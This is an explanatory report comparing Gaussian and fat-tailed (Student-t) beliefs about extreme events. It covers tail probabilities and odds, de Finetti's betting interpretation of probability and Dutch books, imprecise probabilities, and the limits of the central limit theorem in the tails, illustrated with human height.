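# Gaussian and Fat-Tailed Beliefs About Extreme Events

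## Probability distributions, tails and odds

A probability distribution describes an uncertain quantity by giving the probability of every range of values it might take. The most familiar is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, whose graph is the bell curve. It arises when many small independent influences add up, and scientists, pollsters and banks use it to describe errors and fluctuations. A centre and a width specify it completely, so people often state a belief in the form "the answer is 100, give or take 10". If that belief is Gaussian, the same two numbers also determine how sure the person is that the answer is not 150.

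If the speaker has a Gaussian in mind, they give odds of about 3.5 million to 1 that the answer does not exceed 150. Under one bell-shaped distribution with the same centre and width but a fatter tail, the odds are about 616 to 1. Researchers use fat-tailed distributions for quantities that occasionally take enormous values. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of environmental economics, found them in the damage from natural disasters, the spread of infectious diseases and estimates of how far the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Calculating either set of odds from "give or take 10" requires a few definitions.

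### Density, mean and standard deviation

Probability has two common readings. Frequentists define it as the share of trials in which something happens over an endless run of identical experiments. Bayesians define it as a degree of belief, which shows in the bets a person would accept. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *VERaiPHY*, a statistics guide for physicists, note that a Bayesian can assign a probability to a single event or to a fixed but unknown constant, and that people with different knowledge may assign different probabilities. The same mathematics applies to both readings. The question about 150 needs the Bayesian one because the answer either exceeds 150 or doesn't, and there is no run of trials to count.

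For a quantity that varies continuously, the probability of any single exact value is zero. Statisticians therefore work with a density, a curve whose area over a range equals the probability of that range. The total area is 1. The height of the curve is not a probability and can exceed 1. A Gaussian with centre 100 and width 10 has a height of about 0.04 at its centre, so the quantity has about a 4% chance of lying between 99.5 and 100.5. Measuring the same quantity in units a hundred times as large raises the height at the centre to about 4.

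The mean is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its density. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, or sigma. Because the distances are squared, a value 50 away from the mean adds 25 times as much to the variance as an equally likely value 10 away.

Under the simplest convention in the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a chapter of the standard reference work on particle physics, the number after "plus or minus" is one standard deviation. Physicists usually switch to another kind of interval when the density is not Gaussian, so a listener who hears only "100, give or take 10" may fairly assume a Gaussian with a sigma of 10, which puts 150 five sigma above the mean. But some people mean a range that should hold the answer 95% of the time. For a Gaussian, that implies a sigma of about 5 and puts 150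 nearly ten sigma above the mean. It is worth asking which meaning is intended, because the Gaussian probability of exceeding 150 is less than one in 10²² under the 95% reading.

The tail probability is the probability that the quantity exceeds a given high value. On the graph, it is the area under the density curve to the right of that value.

### Why the Gaussian tail collapses

The Gaussian density with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

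f(x) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

where exp(y) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power y. The fraction in front only makes the total area equal 1. What matters for the tail is the exponent. Write z for the distance from the mean in sigmas, and the exponent is simply −z²/2.

Each further sigma divides the height of the Gaussian curve by a larger factor because the exponent contains the square of z. If it contained z without the square, the factor would stay the same. Moving from the mean to 1 sigma divides the height by about 1.6, from 1 to 2 sigma by 4.5, from 2 to 3 by 12, from 3 to 4 by 33, and from 4 to 5 by 90. At 5 sigma, the curve is less than four millionths of its peak height.

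The tail probability behaves in much the same way. It has no simple formula, but it can be looked up in tables such as John D. Cook's *Table of normal tail probabilities*, which runs to 100 sigma. By those figures, an event beyond 2 sigma is 7 times rarer than one beyond 1 sigma. An event beyond 6 sigma is 290 times rarer than one beyond 5, and an event beyond 11 is about 40,000 times rarer than one beyond 10. Our speaker's probability that the answer exceeds 150 is 0.000000287.

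### A fat-tailed distribution for comparison

The Student-t distribution is also symmetric about a single smooth peak. Friedrich Helmert introduced it in 1875, according to *Adaptive Student's t-distribution with method of moments moving estimator* (2023). Its name comes from William Sealy Gosset, who published a 1908 paper on it under the pseudonym "Student". Besides a centre and a scale, it has a third parameter, the degrees of freedom, written ν. The distribution has fat tails when ν is small and becomes practically Gaussian as ν grows.

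Three degrees of freedom make a convenient standard for comparison because with two or fewer the variance is infinite, so events can't be measured in standard deviations. Three is also realistic. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) mentions in passing that models in finance often correspond to 3 or 4 degrees of freedom.

One adjustment is necessary. The scale in the usual Student-t formula is not the standard deviation. At a scale of 1 the variance is ν/(ν − 2), which for ν = 3 is 3, so the textbook curve is wider than a Gaussian with a sigma of 1. Comparing the two as they stand would mix up width with shape. Shrinking the Student-t by the square root of 3 gives it a standard deviation of exactly 1, and its density becomes

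f(x) = 2 / (π(1 + x²)²)

with x measured in sigmas from the mean. There is a square here as well, but it sits in a denominator instead of an exponent. Far from the centre the 1 hardly matters, the density is close to 2/(πx⁴), and the area beyond x is close to 2/(3πx³), or about 0.21/x³. Doubling the distance then divides the tail probability by about eight. At 5 sigma the approximation gives 0.0017 and the exact calculation 0.00162, roughly 5,600 times the Gaussian figure.

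The fat-tailed distribution puts less probability on moderate deviations than the Gaussian does. Because the two have the same variance, it can't put more probability everywhere away from the centre. About 82% of its probability lies within one sigma of the mean, compared with 68% for the Gaussian. *Variation comparison between infinitely divisible distributions and the normal distribution* (2023) proves that this share exceeds the Gaussian's for every whole number of degrees of freedom from 3 up. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the share at between 75% and 95% for tails like those of financial markets.

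The probability of exceeding 2 sigma is nearly the same under the two distributions, at 2.3% for the Gaussian and 2.0% for the Student-t. At 3 sigma, the probabilities are 0.13% and 0.69%. Someone who checked only how often the true value fell within 2 sigma, on either side, would expect 95.4% under the Gaussian and 95.9% under the Student-t, and would have little chance of telling which was right.

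### Thin, fat and power-law tails

The dividing line between thin and fat tails is the exponential, a tail probability that falls by the same factor with every equal step outward. A distribution is thin-tailed if its tail probability falls at least as fast as an exponential. The Gaussian's falls much faster than that. A distribution is fat-tailed if its tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential, as with the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. Its tail probability falls by a factor of 1.7 from 5 to 6 sigma, 1.3 from 10 to 11, and only 1.03 from 100 to 101.

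A power-law tail is a fat tail in which the probability of exceeding x falls as x to the power of minus alpha. Alpha is the tail exponent, and a smaller alpha means a fatter tail. The tail exponent of a Student-t equals its degrees of freedom, which is 3 here. The average of x to the power p is finite only when p is below alpha, so this Student-t has a finite mean and variance, but its average cubed distance from the mean is infinite.

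The tail exponent determines how fast the tail falls, but not how much probability it contains. Conte and Kelly give the example of a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with a tail exponent of 3. It has a 1.5% chance of exceeding its mean by more than 3 sigma, about twice the chance for a Student-t with the same exponent. The Pareto distribution has no lower tail, so its large deviations are all above the mean.

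Taleb shows how the shape of a distribution's tail affects the way large totals arise by comparing two 3-sigma deviations with one 6-sigma deviation. Under a Gaussian, the probability of exceeding 3 sigma twice in a row is 1.8 in a million, while the probability of exceeding 6 sigma once is about 1 in a billion. A total of that size is therefore far more likely to come from two large deviations than from one enormous one. Taleb admits that this is somewhat simplified, but the simplification does not affect the result. Under a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, the order reverses, and a single 6-sigma deviation is about 20 times as likely as two 3-sigma deviations.

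Authors use these terms differently. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a tail fat when the distribution's moment generating function is infinite. That function is the average of exp(tX), where X is the uncertain quantity and t is a positive number. If the tail falls more slowly than every exponential, exp(tX) grows faster than the tail falls, however small t is, so the average is infinite. Weitzman's definition thus amounts to the exponential test above.

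Conte and Kelly call a tail "fat" only if it eventually declines like a Pareto distribution, and use "heavy-tailed" for distributions whose tails fall between the exponential and the power law. Taleb uses "thick tails" for any distribution with a higher kurtosis than the Gaussian, and reserves "fat tails" for extreme cases and power laws. Kurtosis is a measure based on the fourth power of the distance from the mean.

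Definitions of "fat-tailed" differ on the lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian. Weitzman classes it as fat-tailed, while Conte and Kelly class it as heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed. Taleb says it behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very thick-tailed one when its variance is high. This report uses "fat-tailed" in Weitzman's sense, which includes the lognormal, and calls a tail that follows a power law a "power-law tail".

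All these definitions concern what happens as x grows without limit. At any particular point, which of two distributions gives the higher probability also depends on their widths. If the speaker keeps the Gaussian but says "give or take 20", then 150 is only 2.5 sigma away, and the probability of exceeding it is 0.6%, nearly four times what the fat-tailed distribution with a sigma of 10 gives. At 200 the order is reversed, with 0.0000003 for the wide Gaussian and 0.0002 for the narrower Student-t. A person who worries that a Gaussian is too confident about 150 can therefore widen it, but the wider Gaussian will have the same problem further out.

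### From probabilities to odds

If an event has probability p, the odds against it are (1 − p)/p to 1. A probability of 0.2 gives 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1 against. Conversely, odds of k to 1 against mean a probability of 1/(k + 1). For rare events, 1 − p is so close to 1 that the odds are practically 1/p to 1. For example, a probability of one in 617 is equivalent to odds of 616 to 1 against.

Odds carry the same information as probabilities, but they make differences near certainty easier to see. The speaker is 99.99997% sure that the answer does not exceed 150 under the Gaussian, and 99.84% sure under the Student-t with the same mean and sigma. Both sound like certainty, and most people would treat them alike in conversation, but the odds are 3.5 million to 1 under the Gaussian and 616 to 1 under the Student-t.

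### One side or two

Published tables of sigmas differ by a factor of two because some count deviations in only one direction, such as above the mean, and others count deviations in both. John D. Cook lists the two-sided probability of 5 sigma as 0.000000573 and advises readers to divide by two for the one-sided probability. The Particle Data Group gives a formula for each case. In a search for a signal that can only add to a count, only upward fluctuations matter, so the probability is one-sided. The probability is two-sided when a deviation in either direction would be evidence. The 5 sigma threshold at which particle physicists claim a discovery is one-sided, so *Five sigma revisited* (Lyons, 2023) puts the chance of a fluke that large at no more than 3 in 10 million.

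Sources sometimes use both conventions without saying so. *We’re looking for a five-sigma effect*, a teaching page from Columbia University's Nevis Laboratories, gives 3 sigma as 0.3%, which is two-sided, and 5 sigma as one in 3.5 million, which is one-sided. A reader who assumed that both figures followed the same convention would think the ratio between the two probabilities was twice as large as it is.

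Whether to use a one-sided or two-sided probability depends on the question. "Does the answer exceed 150?" is one-sided, while "Is the answer more than 50 away from 100?" is two-sided, and the odds against the latter are about 1.7 million to 1 under the Gaussian. Halving a two-sided probability to get a one-sided one works only for symmetric distributions, so it would fail for a Pareto. Sigma figures here are one-sided unless stated otherwise, so a "5-sigma event" lies at least five standard deviations from the mean in the direction that matters.

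## What a Gaussian belief commits a bettor to

A Gaussian reading of "100, give or take 10" implies odds of about 3.5 million to 1 against an answer above 150, but the speaker may never have thought about those odds. Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985), an Italian mathematician and actuary, interpreted a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A speaker who adopts the Gaussian has set a price for every ticket on the answer, including tickets on 150, 200 and beyond, and can check whether they would really trade at those prices.

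### Probability as a fair price

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A person's fair price for the ticket is the price at which they would as readily buy it as sell it. Under de Finetti's rules, the person names a price, and an opponent then decides which of them buys and how many tickets. Someone who names 70 cents must be willing either to pay 70 cents for each ticket or to take 70 cents and owe $1 if the event happens. The opponent will sell if the price is too high and buy if it is too low. The person's probability for the event is their fair price in dollars, so a fair price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7.

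Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, probably had the idea slightly earlier. According to *The subjective theory*, he wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death. De Finetti reported having a full exposition by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. His classic account is *La prévision* (1937). Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, treats the two men's arguments as the same apart from emphasis. Ramsey asked what guaranteed sum a person would value as much as the uncertain ticket, while de Finetti asked them to name a price at which they would have to trade.

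In *Theory of Probability* (English translation 1974), de Finetti wanted probability to have "a definition based on a criterion which allows us to measure it". Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues from this passage and others that de Finetti regarded betting as a way to measure an opinion that the person already holds. On the more common reading, the willingness to bet is the opinion. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares measuring belief with weighing an object on a balance against standard kilograms. The distinction matters at extreme odds, where betting may fail to measure an opinion that the person still holds, just as a balance can fail to weigh an object at the end of its range.

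### Why the prices must add up

Prices can be foolish in many ways, but de Finetti ruled out only one: a set of prices that lets the opponent guarantee a profit. Here is a small case. A person prices three tickets on the uncertain answer, each paying $1:

- 15 cents if the answer lies above 110 but not above 120
- 5 cents if it lies above 120
- 16 cents if it lies above 110.

The opponent sells the person the tickets on "110 to 120" and "above 120" for a total of 20 cents, and buys the person's ticket on "above 110" for 16 cents. The person loses 4 cents whatever the answer is.

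| Answer | Person collects | Person owes | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 or less | nothing | nothing | 4 cents lost |
| Above 110, up to 120 | $1 | $1 | 4 cents lost |
| Above 120 | $1 | $1 | 4 cents lost |

The same trades work against any prices that break the addition rule. Let a and b be the prices of tickets on two events that cannot both happen, and c the price of a ticket that pays if either does. If a + b is greater than c, the person loses a + b − c whatever happens. If a + b is less than c, the opponent reverses every trade and the person loses c − a − b, so the person avoids a sure loss only when c = a + b. If a ticket's price is above $1 or below zero, a single trade at that price guarantees a loss.

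De Finetti called prices coherent when no combination of bets can turn them into a certain loss. English-speaking philosophers call the losing combination a Dutch book. Wheeler states the theorem that a person avoids sure loss if and only if their prices obey the axioms of probability, with the addition rule applying to any finite number of mutually exclusive events. The proof that obeying the axioms prevents sure loss is short. If the prices are probabilities, each trade has an average gain of zero when weighted by those probabilities, and so does any combination of trades. A combination whose average gain is zero cannot lose money in every case.

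### How fast the Gaussian odds grow

Coherence lets the speaker choose any distribution, but having chosen a Gaussian, they must accept its prices in the tail. A short derivation gives those prices to a good approximation. Write φ(x) for the Gaussian density at x sigmas from the mean, with sigma as the unit. The probability of exceeding k sigma is the area under φ from k to infinity. Everywhere in that range x/k is at least 1, so multiplying the density by x/k can only make the area larger:

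P(X > k) = ∫ φ(x) dx < (1/k) ∫ x φ(x) dx = φ(k)/k

where both integrals run from k to infinity. The last step works because the slope of φ(x) is −x φ(x), which makes the area under x φ(x) beyond k exactly φ(k). The tail probability is therefore a little less than the density at k divided by k. At 5 sigma this formula is 4% too high, and at 10 sigma it is 1% too high.

Taking natural logarithms, the log-odds against exceeding k sigma come to about

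k²/2 + ln k + 0.92

and the k²/2 soon dominates. It supplies 12.5 of the 15.1 at 5 sigma and 50 of the 53.2 at 10 sigma. For the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the log-odds are roughly 3 ln k + 1.55. Going from 5 sigma to 10 adds 38 to the log-odds under the Gaussian and only 2 under the Student-t.

| Distance above the mean | Gaussian probability | Student-t probability | Gaussian odds against | Student-t odds against |
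|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sigma | 0.159 | 0.091 | 5.3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 sigma | 0.0228 | 0.0203 | 43 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| 3 sigma | 0.00135 | 0.0069 | 740 to 1 | 143 to 1 |
| 4 sigma | 0.000032 | 0.0031 | 32,000 to 1 | 323 to 1 |
| 5 sigma | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0016 | 3.5 million to 1 | 616 to 1 |
| 10 sigma | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |

The two tail probabilities are equal at about 2.1 sigma, so a count of deviations beyond 2 sigma will hardly distinguish the two beliefs. Counts beyond 1 sigma are more informative. In 1,000 observations, the expected number more than 1 sigma above the mean is 159 under the Gaussian and 91 under the Student-t, but this difference helps only someone who knows sigma independently of the data. A forecaster who sees too few moderate deviations may well decide that the bell curve is too wide and narrow it. To cover the middle 68% of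 the Student-t, a Gaussian needs a sigma of 6.9 instead of 10. The narrower Gaussian fits the middle better but the tail far worse, because it puts 150 more than 7 sigma from the mean and raises the odds against exceeding it to over 4 trillion to 1.

### One ticket on a 5-sigma event

At the Gaussian probability, $1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays about $3.49 million if the answer exceeds 150. The speaker should be as willing to sell the ticket for $1 as to buy it.

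Now suppose they sell such tickets on many separate questions, and the Student-t with the same mean and sigma correctly describes the answers. A ticket then pays out about once in 617 trials, so the average payout is about $5,650 per ticket, compared with the $1 the seller charged. After 100 sales, though, the seller still has an 85% chance of having paid out nothing and being $100 ahead. The chance of at least one payout passes 50% only after about 430 sales.

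Someone with a fat-tailed Student-t belief also has to accept bets that lose money on average if the Gaussian is correct. They regard $1 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $617 on the same event. If the Gaussian is correct, they can buy 1,000 of these tickets and almost certainly lose the whole $1,000. They also have to sell, for 9.1 cents, tickets that pay $1 if the answer exceeds 110. Each of these is worth 15.9 cents under the Gaussian, so they lose nearly 7 cents a ticket on average.

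A bettor with fat-tailed beliefs can expect long losing runs even if those beliefs are correct. If the Student-t is right, 1,000 tickets on separate 5-sigma events still have a 20% chance of all losing. A thousand straight losses are only about five times as likely under the Gaussian as under the Student-t. After such a run, an observer who initially thought the two equally likely would still give the Student-t a one-in-six chance of being right.

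### What happens beyond 150

Both beliefs also fix the prices of bets that apply only after a surprise. A conditional ticket is refunded if its condition fails. To be coherent, the price of a $1 ticket must equal the probability that both the condition and the event bet on occur, divided by the probability of the condition. If the ticket is on the answer exceeding 200, on the condition that it exceeds 150, the fair price is 13 cents under the Student-t and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ dollars under the Gaussian.

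Someone with a Gaussian belief must thus be astonished to learn that the answer exceeds 150, yet remain practically certain that it does not exceed 200. Few people would bet at those odds. John D. Cook advises people to question their model if it gave astronomically large odds against an event they have seen, and he made his table partly to encourage scepticism about claims of "25 sigma events". Someone who already knows they would follow this advice after seeing a value above 150 should price the conditional ticket accordingly today, and if they do, their belief was not Gaussian to begin with.

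Given that the answer exceeds 150, the chance that it exceeds 160 is 0.3% under the Gaussian and 59% under the Student-t.

De Finetti's scheme covers amounts as well as events. The person names a price µ for an uncertain quantity X, the opponent chooses a number c, and the person receives c(X − µ), or pays the opponent if it is negative. Wheeler explains that the person must buy |c| units of X if c is positive and sell them if it is negative. The price is the average of X under the person's distribution, which is the probability that X is 1 when X can only be 1 or 0.

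A contract pays $1 million for every unit by which the answer exceeds 150, and nothing otherwise. Its fair price is 53 cents under the Gaussian and about $41,000 under the Student-t, a ratio of 78,000. For a ticket with a fixed payout, the ratio was only about 5,650. The gap widens because the two beliefs differ in the expected size of the overshoot as well as its probability. If the answer exceeds 150, the expected overshoot is 0.19 sigma (1.9 units) under the Gaussian and 2.56 sigma (nearly 26 units) under the Student-t.

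The Gaussian overshoot is small because the density falls so steeply. Just beyond k sigma, the density drops by a factor of about e every 1/k sigma, so the typical overshoot is about 1/k sigma, or 0.1 sigma at a threshold of 10 sigma. For a pure power law with tail exponent alpha, the expected overshoot is the threshold divided by alpha − 1. With an exponent of 3, that gives 2.5 sigma at a threshold of 5 sigma and 5 sigma at a threshold of 10 sigma. If a bettor learns only that a value has passed a distant threshold, a Gaussian belief implies that it is probably just past it, while this power law gives an expected value 50% beyond it.

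### Coherent and still wrong

The Gaussian believer's prices are consistent with each other because each is an area under the same curve, whose total area is 1. No opponent can therefore construct a Dutch book against them. The same is true of prices based on the Student-t. The seller of $1 tickets in the example loses money because the belief does not match the world, and no one could have deduced that loss from the prices alone.

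De Finetti went further and held that evidence cannot strictly refute a probabilistic theory. "Every possible result is possible", he said in published lectures that Berkovitz quotes. A 10-sigma event has a positive probability under a Gaussian, so it would not contradict one. But he also allowed that people may have good practical reasons to replace a theory that serves them badly.

Critics have therefore accused de Finetti of allowing almost anything. The philosopher Alan Hájek says the view permits states of belief "that we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz replies that coherence was the lesser of de Finetti's two demands. De Finetti also expected a probability to come from rigorous reasoning on all the available information. A speaker who used a bell curve out of habit, without considering the tail, would fail that standard despite having coherent prices. So would a speaker who picked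 a fat tail out of general caution. De Finetti's argument expresses the disagreement between the two speakers in dollars, but choosing between them requires evidence about the quantity itself.

### Where betting stops measuring belief

All of this assumes that the price a person names for a bet reveals what they believe. That assumption is reasonable at odds of 3 to 1, but it has several problems at 3.5 million to 1.

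The seller may not have the money to pay a winning ticket. A promise of $3.49 million from someone with $50,000 is mostly worthless, and a buyer who knows this will pay less for it. At 10 sigma, a Gaussian believer's $1 ticket would have to pay $1.3 × 10²³, which nobody has.

Even a seller who can pay may not value every dollar equally. Suppose a person has $4 million, and a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to them however much they have. If fully convinced of the Gaussian, they would pay at most 72 cents for the ticket that pays $3.49 million, but would want at least $2.36 to sell it, because paying out would cost them most of their wealth. Someone with the same preferences but less money than the payout would not sell at any price. Reading probabilities directly from the buying and selling prices would therefore give two different answers for the same belief. According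 to Berkovitz, de Finetti himself worried that the value of money does not rise in proportion to the amount.

A seller may also refuse because the buyer might know something. Suppose the seller thinks there is one chance in a million that the buyer has already seen the answer and knows that it exceeds 150. That suspicion alone adds $3.49 to the expected cost of a ticket sold for $1. The refusal would then reflect doubt about the buyer more than about the bell curve. De Finetti saw a related problem, that a person facing a bookmaker has strategic reasons to misstate their probabilities. In later work he preferred scoring rules, which penalise a forecast according to the outcome and need no opponent.

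Some tickets are also impossible to collect on. If a ticket pays when a catastrophe destroys the economy, an optimist and a pessimist would both price it near zero, because the seller and the currency may both be gone by the time it pays. De Finetti restricted probability to events that someone could verify, and Berkovitz gives a reason that applies here, which is that unsettled bets never produce the losses that are supposed to expose incoherence. Yet a catastrophe either happens or does not, and people have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. A belief about how likely it is can guide that decision even if no betting price reveals the belief.

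Karnofsky (2014), at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the general objection in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. He would hesitate to offer million-to-one odds at meaningful stakes on almost anything, including the proposition that there is no flying spaghetti monster behind his head. This does not mean he thinks the monster has a one-in-a-million chance of being there. He would prefer not to bet in either direction at such odds, so the thought experiment does not give a probability.

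Karnofsky was concerned about what people infer from this reluctance. When they feel unsure, they refuse to go below one in a million, then multiply that probability by the claimed benefit. A charity that claims it might save 10⁵⁰ lives is then valued at 10⁴⁴ lives. He also noted that avoiding small probabilities is hard to square with the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1. If someone gives each of ten million mutually exclusive possibilities at least one chance in a million, the total is at least 10, and an opponent can make a Dutch book against them. An extreme probability is therefore not a mistake in itself, since each ticket in a fair lottery of ten million has a one in ten million chance of winning.

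### Small stakes, two prices and Cromwell's rule

Keeping the stakes small deals with limited funds and the changing value of money. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, point out that capping all gains and losses at any chosen amount does not change which prices are coherent. The cap can be low enough that the value of money is practically constant. A ticket that pays $100 if the answer exceeds 150 has a fair price of 0.003 cents under the Gaussian and 16 cents under the Student-t.

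No one can confidently price a ticket at 0.003 cents rather than 0.001, but an offer of 1 cent can still distinguish the two beliefs. The Gaussian believer would be getting about 350 times the fair price and should sell as many tickets on separate questions as they can, while the Student-t believer should refuse. Conditional tickets also help, because their prices can lie in a familiar range. For example, a ticket on the answer exceeding 160, given that it exceeds 150, is worth 0.3 cents to the Gaussian believer and 59 cents to the Student-t believer. But people have little reason to think hard about these prices when the buyer almost always gets a refund. No small bet can distinguish someone whose probability is 10⁻¹² from someone whose probability is 10⁻²⁴.

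A different reply is to drop the requirement of a single price. The statistician C.A.B. Smith in 1961, and Peter Williams independently in the 1970s, let a person name one price for buying and another for selling. Peter Walley built this into a general theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). In Wheeler's example, a person will pay up to 30 cents for a $1 ticket and will sell it for 70 cents or more. They need not trade at prices in between, but the prices they name must still not expose them to a sure loss.

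This fits both Karnofsky's refusal to bet either way and the tail problem. Suppose a person cannot decide between the Gaussian and the Student-t, and trades only when both make the trade acceptable. They would buy a ticket that pays $1 on a 2-sigma event for up to 2.0 cents and sell it for 2.3 cents or more. They would buy the $3.49 million ticket on a 5-sigma event for up to $1 and sell it for $5,650 or more. The much wider gap at 5 sigma reflects how little the person knows about events that far out.

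De Finetti did not like the idea of separate buying and selling prices. In 1962, he and the American statistician Leonard Savage argued that a person with two prices would do worse than one with a single price in the middle. Vicig and Seidenfeld retell their example with euros. A vendor offers 100 tickets that each pay €100 if an event happens, at prices of €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and 100 more at the same prices that pay if it does not. A person with a probability of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it. A person who buys only at 0.53 or less and sells only at 0.73 or more takes 53 and 27, and ends up with €90 less than the first person whether or not the event happens.

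Vicig and Seidenfeld answer that the example is wrong to apply the two prices to each ticket separately. A sensible person with two prices would compare combinations of tickets and reject any that another combination beats in every case. They could then buy the same tickets as the person with a single price. This answer seems right, since nothing in Walley's theory requires anyone to turn down a sure €90. De Finetti's complaint that calculating with ranges can give results too vague to be useful is stronger, and Vicig and Seidenfeld agree that this can happen. For example, a range between $1 and $5,650 is little help to someone deciding whether to insure against a 5-sigma event.

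Karnofsky suggests that when people ask themselves what odds they would give, they usually consult one model in their heads and not their overall belief. The figure of 3.5 million to 1 may come from such a model. It is correct if the bell curve is correct, but the speaker may be much less sure of the bell curve than those odds imply. Cromwell's rule, which forbids probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 for anything that logic alone does not settle, applies to the bell curve too. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it might be mistaken. A person who assigned an event zero probability would give away tickets that paid any amount if it happened, and so could lose but never gain.

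The rule also protects a person's ability to learn. Under Bayes' theorem, the new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability, or density, under the first hypothesis to that under the second. If the old odds are zero, no evidence can raise them.

A Gaussian gives every range of values some probability, even 100 sigma out, so it satisfies the rule about events. But a person who is certain that the curve is Gaussian breaks the rule by giving zero probability to every other shape. Suppose someone gives the Student-t one chance in a thousand and the Gaussian the rest, then observes a single value at 6 sigma. The Student-t density there is about 77,000 times the Gaussian density, so they should now favour the Student-t by about 77 to 1. Someone who began certain of the Gaussian would conclude from the same value only that something very unlikely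 had happened.

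## Why doubt about the model fattens the tails

Someone who assigns the Gaussian a probability of 99.9% needs reasons for favouring it, and there are two good mathematical ones. The central limit theorem shows that the sum of many independent influences is approximately Gaussian, but it guarantees little about the accuracy of this approximation far from the mean. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the Gaussian is the belief that assumes least when a person knows only a mean and a variance, though people seldom know the variance.

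### What the central limit theorem guarantees

If n independent influences have the same distribution, with finite variance, the probability that their sum exceeds its mean by more than a given number of standard deviations (sigmas) approaches the Gaussian tail probability as n grows, whatever that distribution is. The convergence can be quick. The number of heads in 100 fair coin flips has a mean of 50 and a sigma of 5. The exact probability of at least 60 heads is 2.84%, and the Gaussian approximation is 2.87%, with the cut-off at 59.5 to allow for whole numbers.

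Getting 100 heads in 100 fair coin flips is exactly 10 sigma above the mean. Its probability is 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, but the Gaussian probability of 10 sigma or more is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, about ten million times too high. The absolute error is negligible, but the relative error matters to a bettor because it makes the fair payout wrong by the same factor.

The two kinds of error have separate theorems, as *Cramér's moderate deviations for martingales with applications* (2022) explains. The Berry–Esseen bound, from the early 1940s, covers absolute error. In the version that Fang, Liu and Shao (2021), in *Cramér-type Moderate Deviation for Quadratic Forms with a Fast Rate*, give, the true tail probability differs from the Gaussian one by at most

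E|X|³ / √n

where E|X|³ is the average cubed size of one influence, measured in its own sigmas from its mean. For a coin flip this average is 1, so a million flips guarantee an error of no more than 0.001. That is excellent near the middle and useless at 5 sigma, where the whole probability is 0.000000287. The bound shrinks to that size only after about 12 trillion flips.

Harald Cramér's 1938 theorem covers relative error but has stricter conditions. The influences must have thin tails, and the distance in sigmas must be small compared with the sixth root of n. Fang and colleagues note that this range cannot be extended in general. So n must be large compared with 15,625 for a 5-sigma event and with a million for a 10-sigma event.

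Sums of exponential influences approach a Gaussian slowly in the tail. Each influence is skewed, with a tail exactly on the border between thin and fat, and exceeds its mean by 5 sigma about 8,600 times as often as a Gaussian would. For a sum of 100 influences the factor is 21, and for a sum of 10,000 it is still 1.5.

People often care about a fixed distance from the mean instead of a fixed number of sigmas, and at a fixed distance, adding influences can increase the Gaussian approximation's relative error. Cook (2018) plots the average of N exponential quantities against its Gaussian approximation in *Relative error in the central limit theorem*. As N grows, the absolute error shrinks, but the ratio of the tail probabilities climbs faster with distance from the mean. With 16 quantities, the average is 21 times as likely to exceed twice its mean as the Gaussian implies. With 100, it is about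 240 million times as likely, because the same distance is 10 sigma instead of 4.

If the influences have power-law tails, Cramér's theorem does not apply. Consider the sum of 10,000 independent quantities, each following a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The central limit theorem still holds because the variance is finite, and the middle of the sum's distribution looks Gaussian. But the sum exceeds its mean by at least 10 sigma about twice in a million trials, usually because one of the 10,000 quantities was huge.

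### The tallest woman

Human height is the standard textbook example of a Gaussian, and the central limit theorem explains why it works so well. Cook points out that many genes and environmental factors each add or subtract a little height, whereas a single gene made Mendel's peas either smooth or wrinkled.

Cook (2008), in *Why heights are not normally distributed*, discusses a textbook exercise about the United States Army's requirement that women be between 58 and 80 inches tall. Under a Gaussian with a mean of 63.6 inches and a sigma of 2.5, 98.7% of women qualify, which Cook finds realistic. But 80 inches is 6.56 sigma above the mean, and the Gaussian probability of exceeding it is between 2 and 3 in 100 billion. The model therefore predicts that there is probably no living woman that tall, when in fact there are many. Cook gives the women's record as 91 inches, about 11 sigma above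 the mean, with a Gaussian probability of 1.9 × 10⁻²⁸. The shortest woman, at 25.5 inches, is 15 sigma below the mean.

Extreme heights mostly have different causes from ordinary variation in height. Gigantism usually comes from a tumour that makes the pituitary gland release too much growth hormone, and a single mutation can cause dwarfism. In such people one influence outweighs all the others, so the theorem's assumption of many small contributions doesn't hold.

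A rare group of this kind is undetectable in ordinary data. Suppose one woman in ten million has a growth disorder, and heights in that group average 80 inches with a sigma of 5. The share of women who qualify for the army changes by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, but the chance that a woman is taller than 91 inches rises from 1.9 × 10⁻²⁸ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, or about four women in 3 billion.

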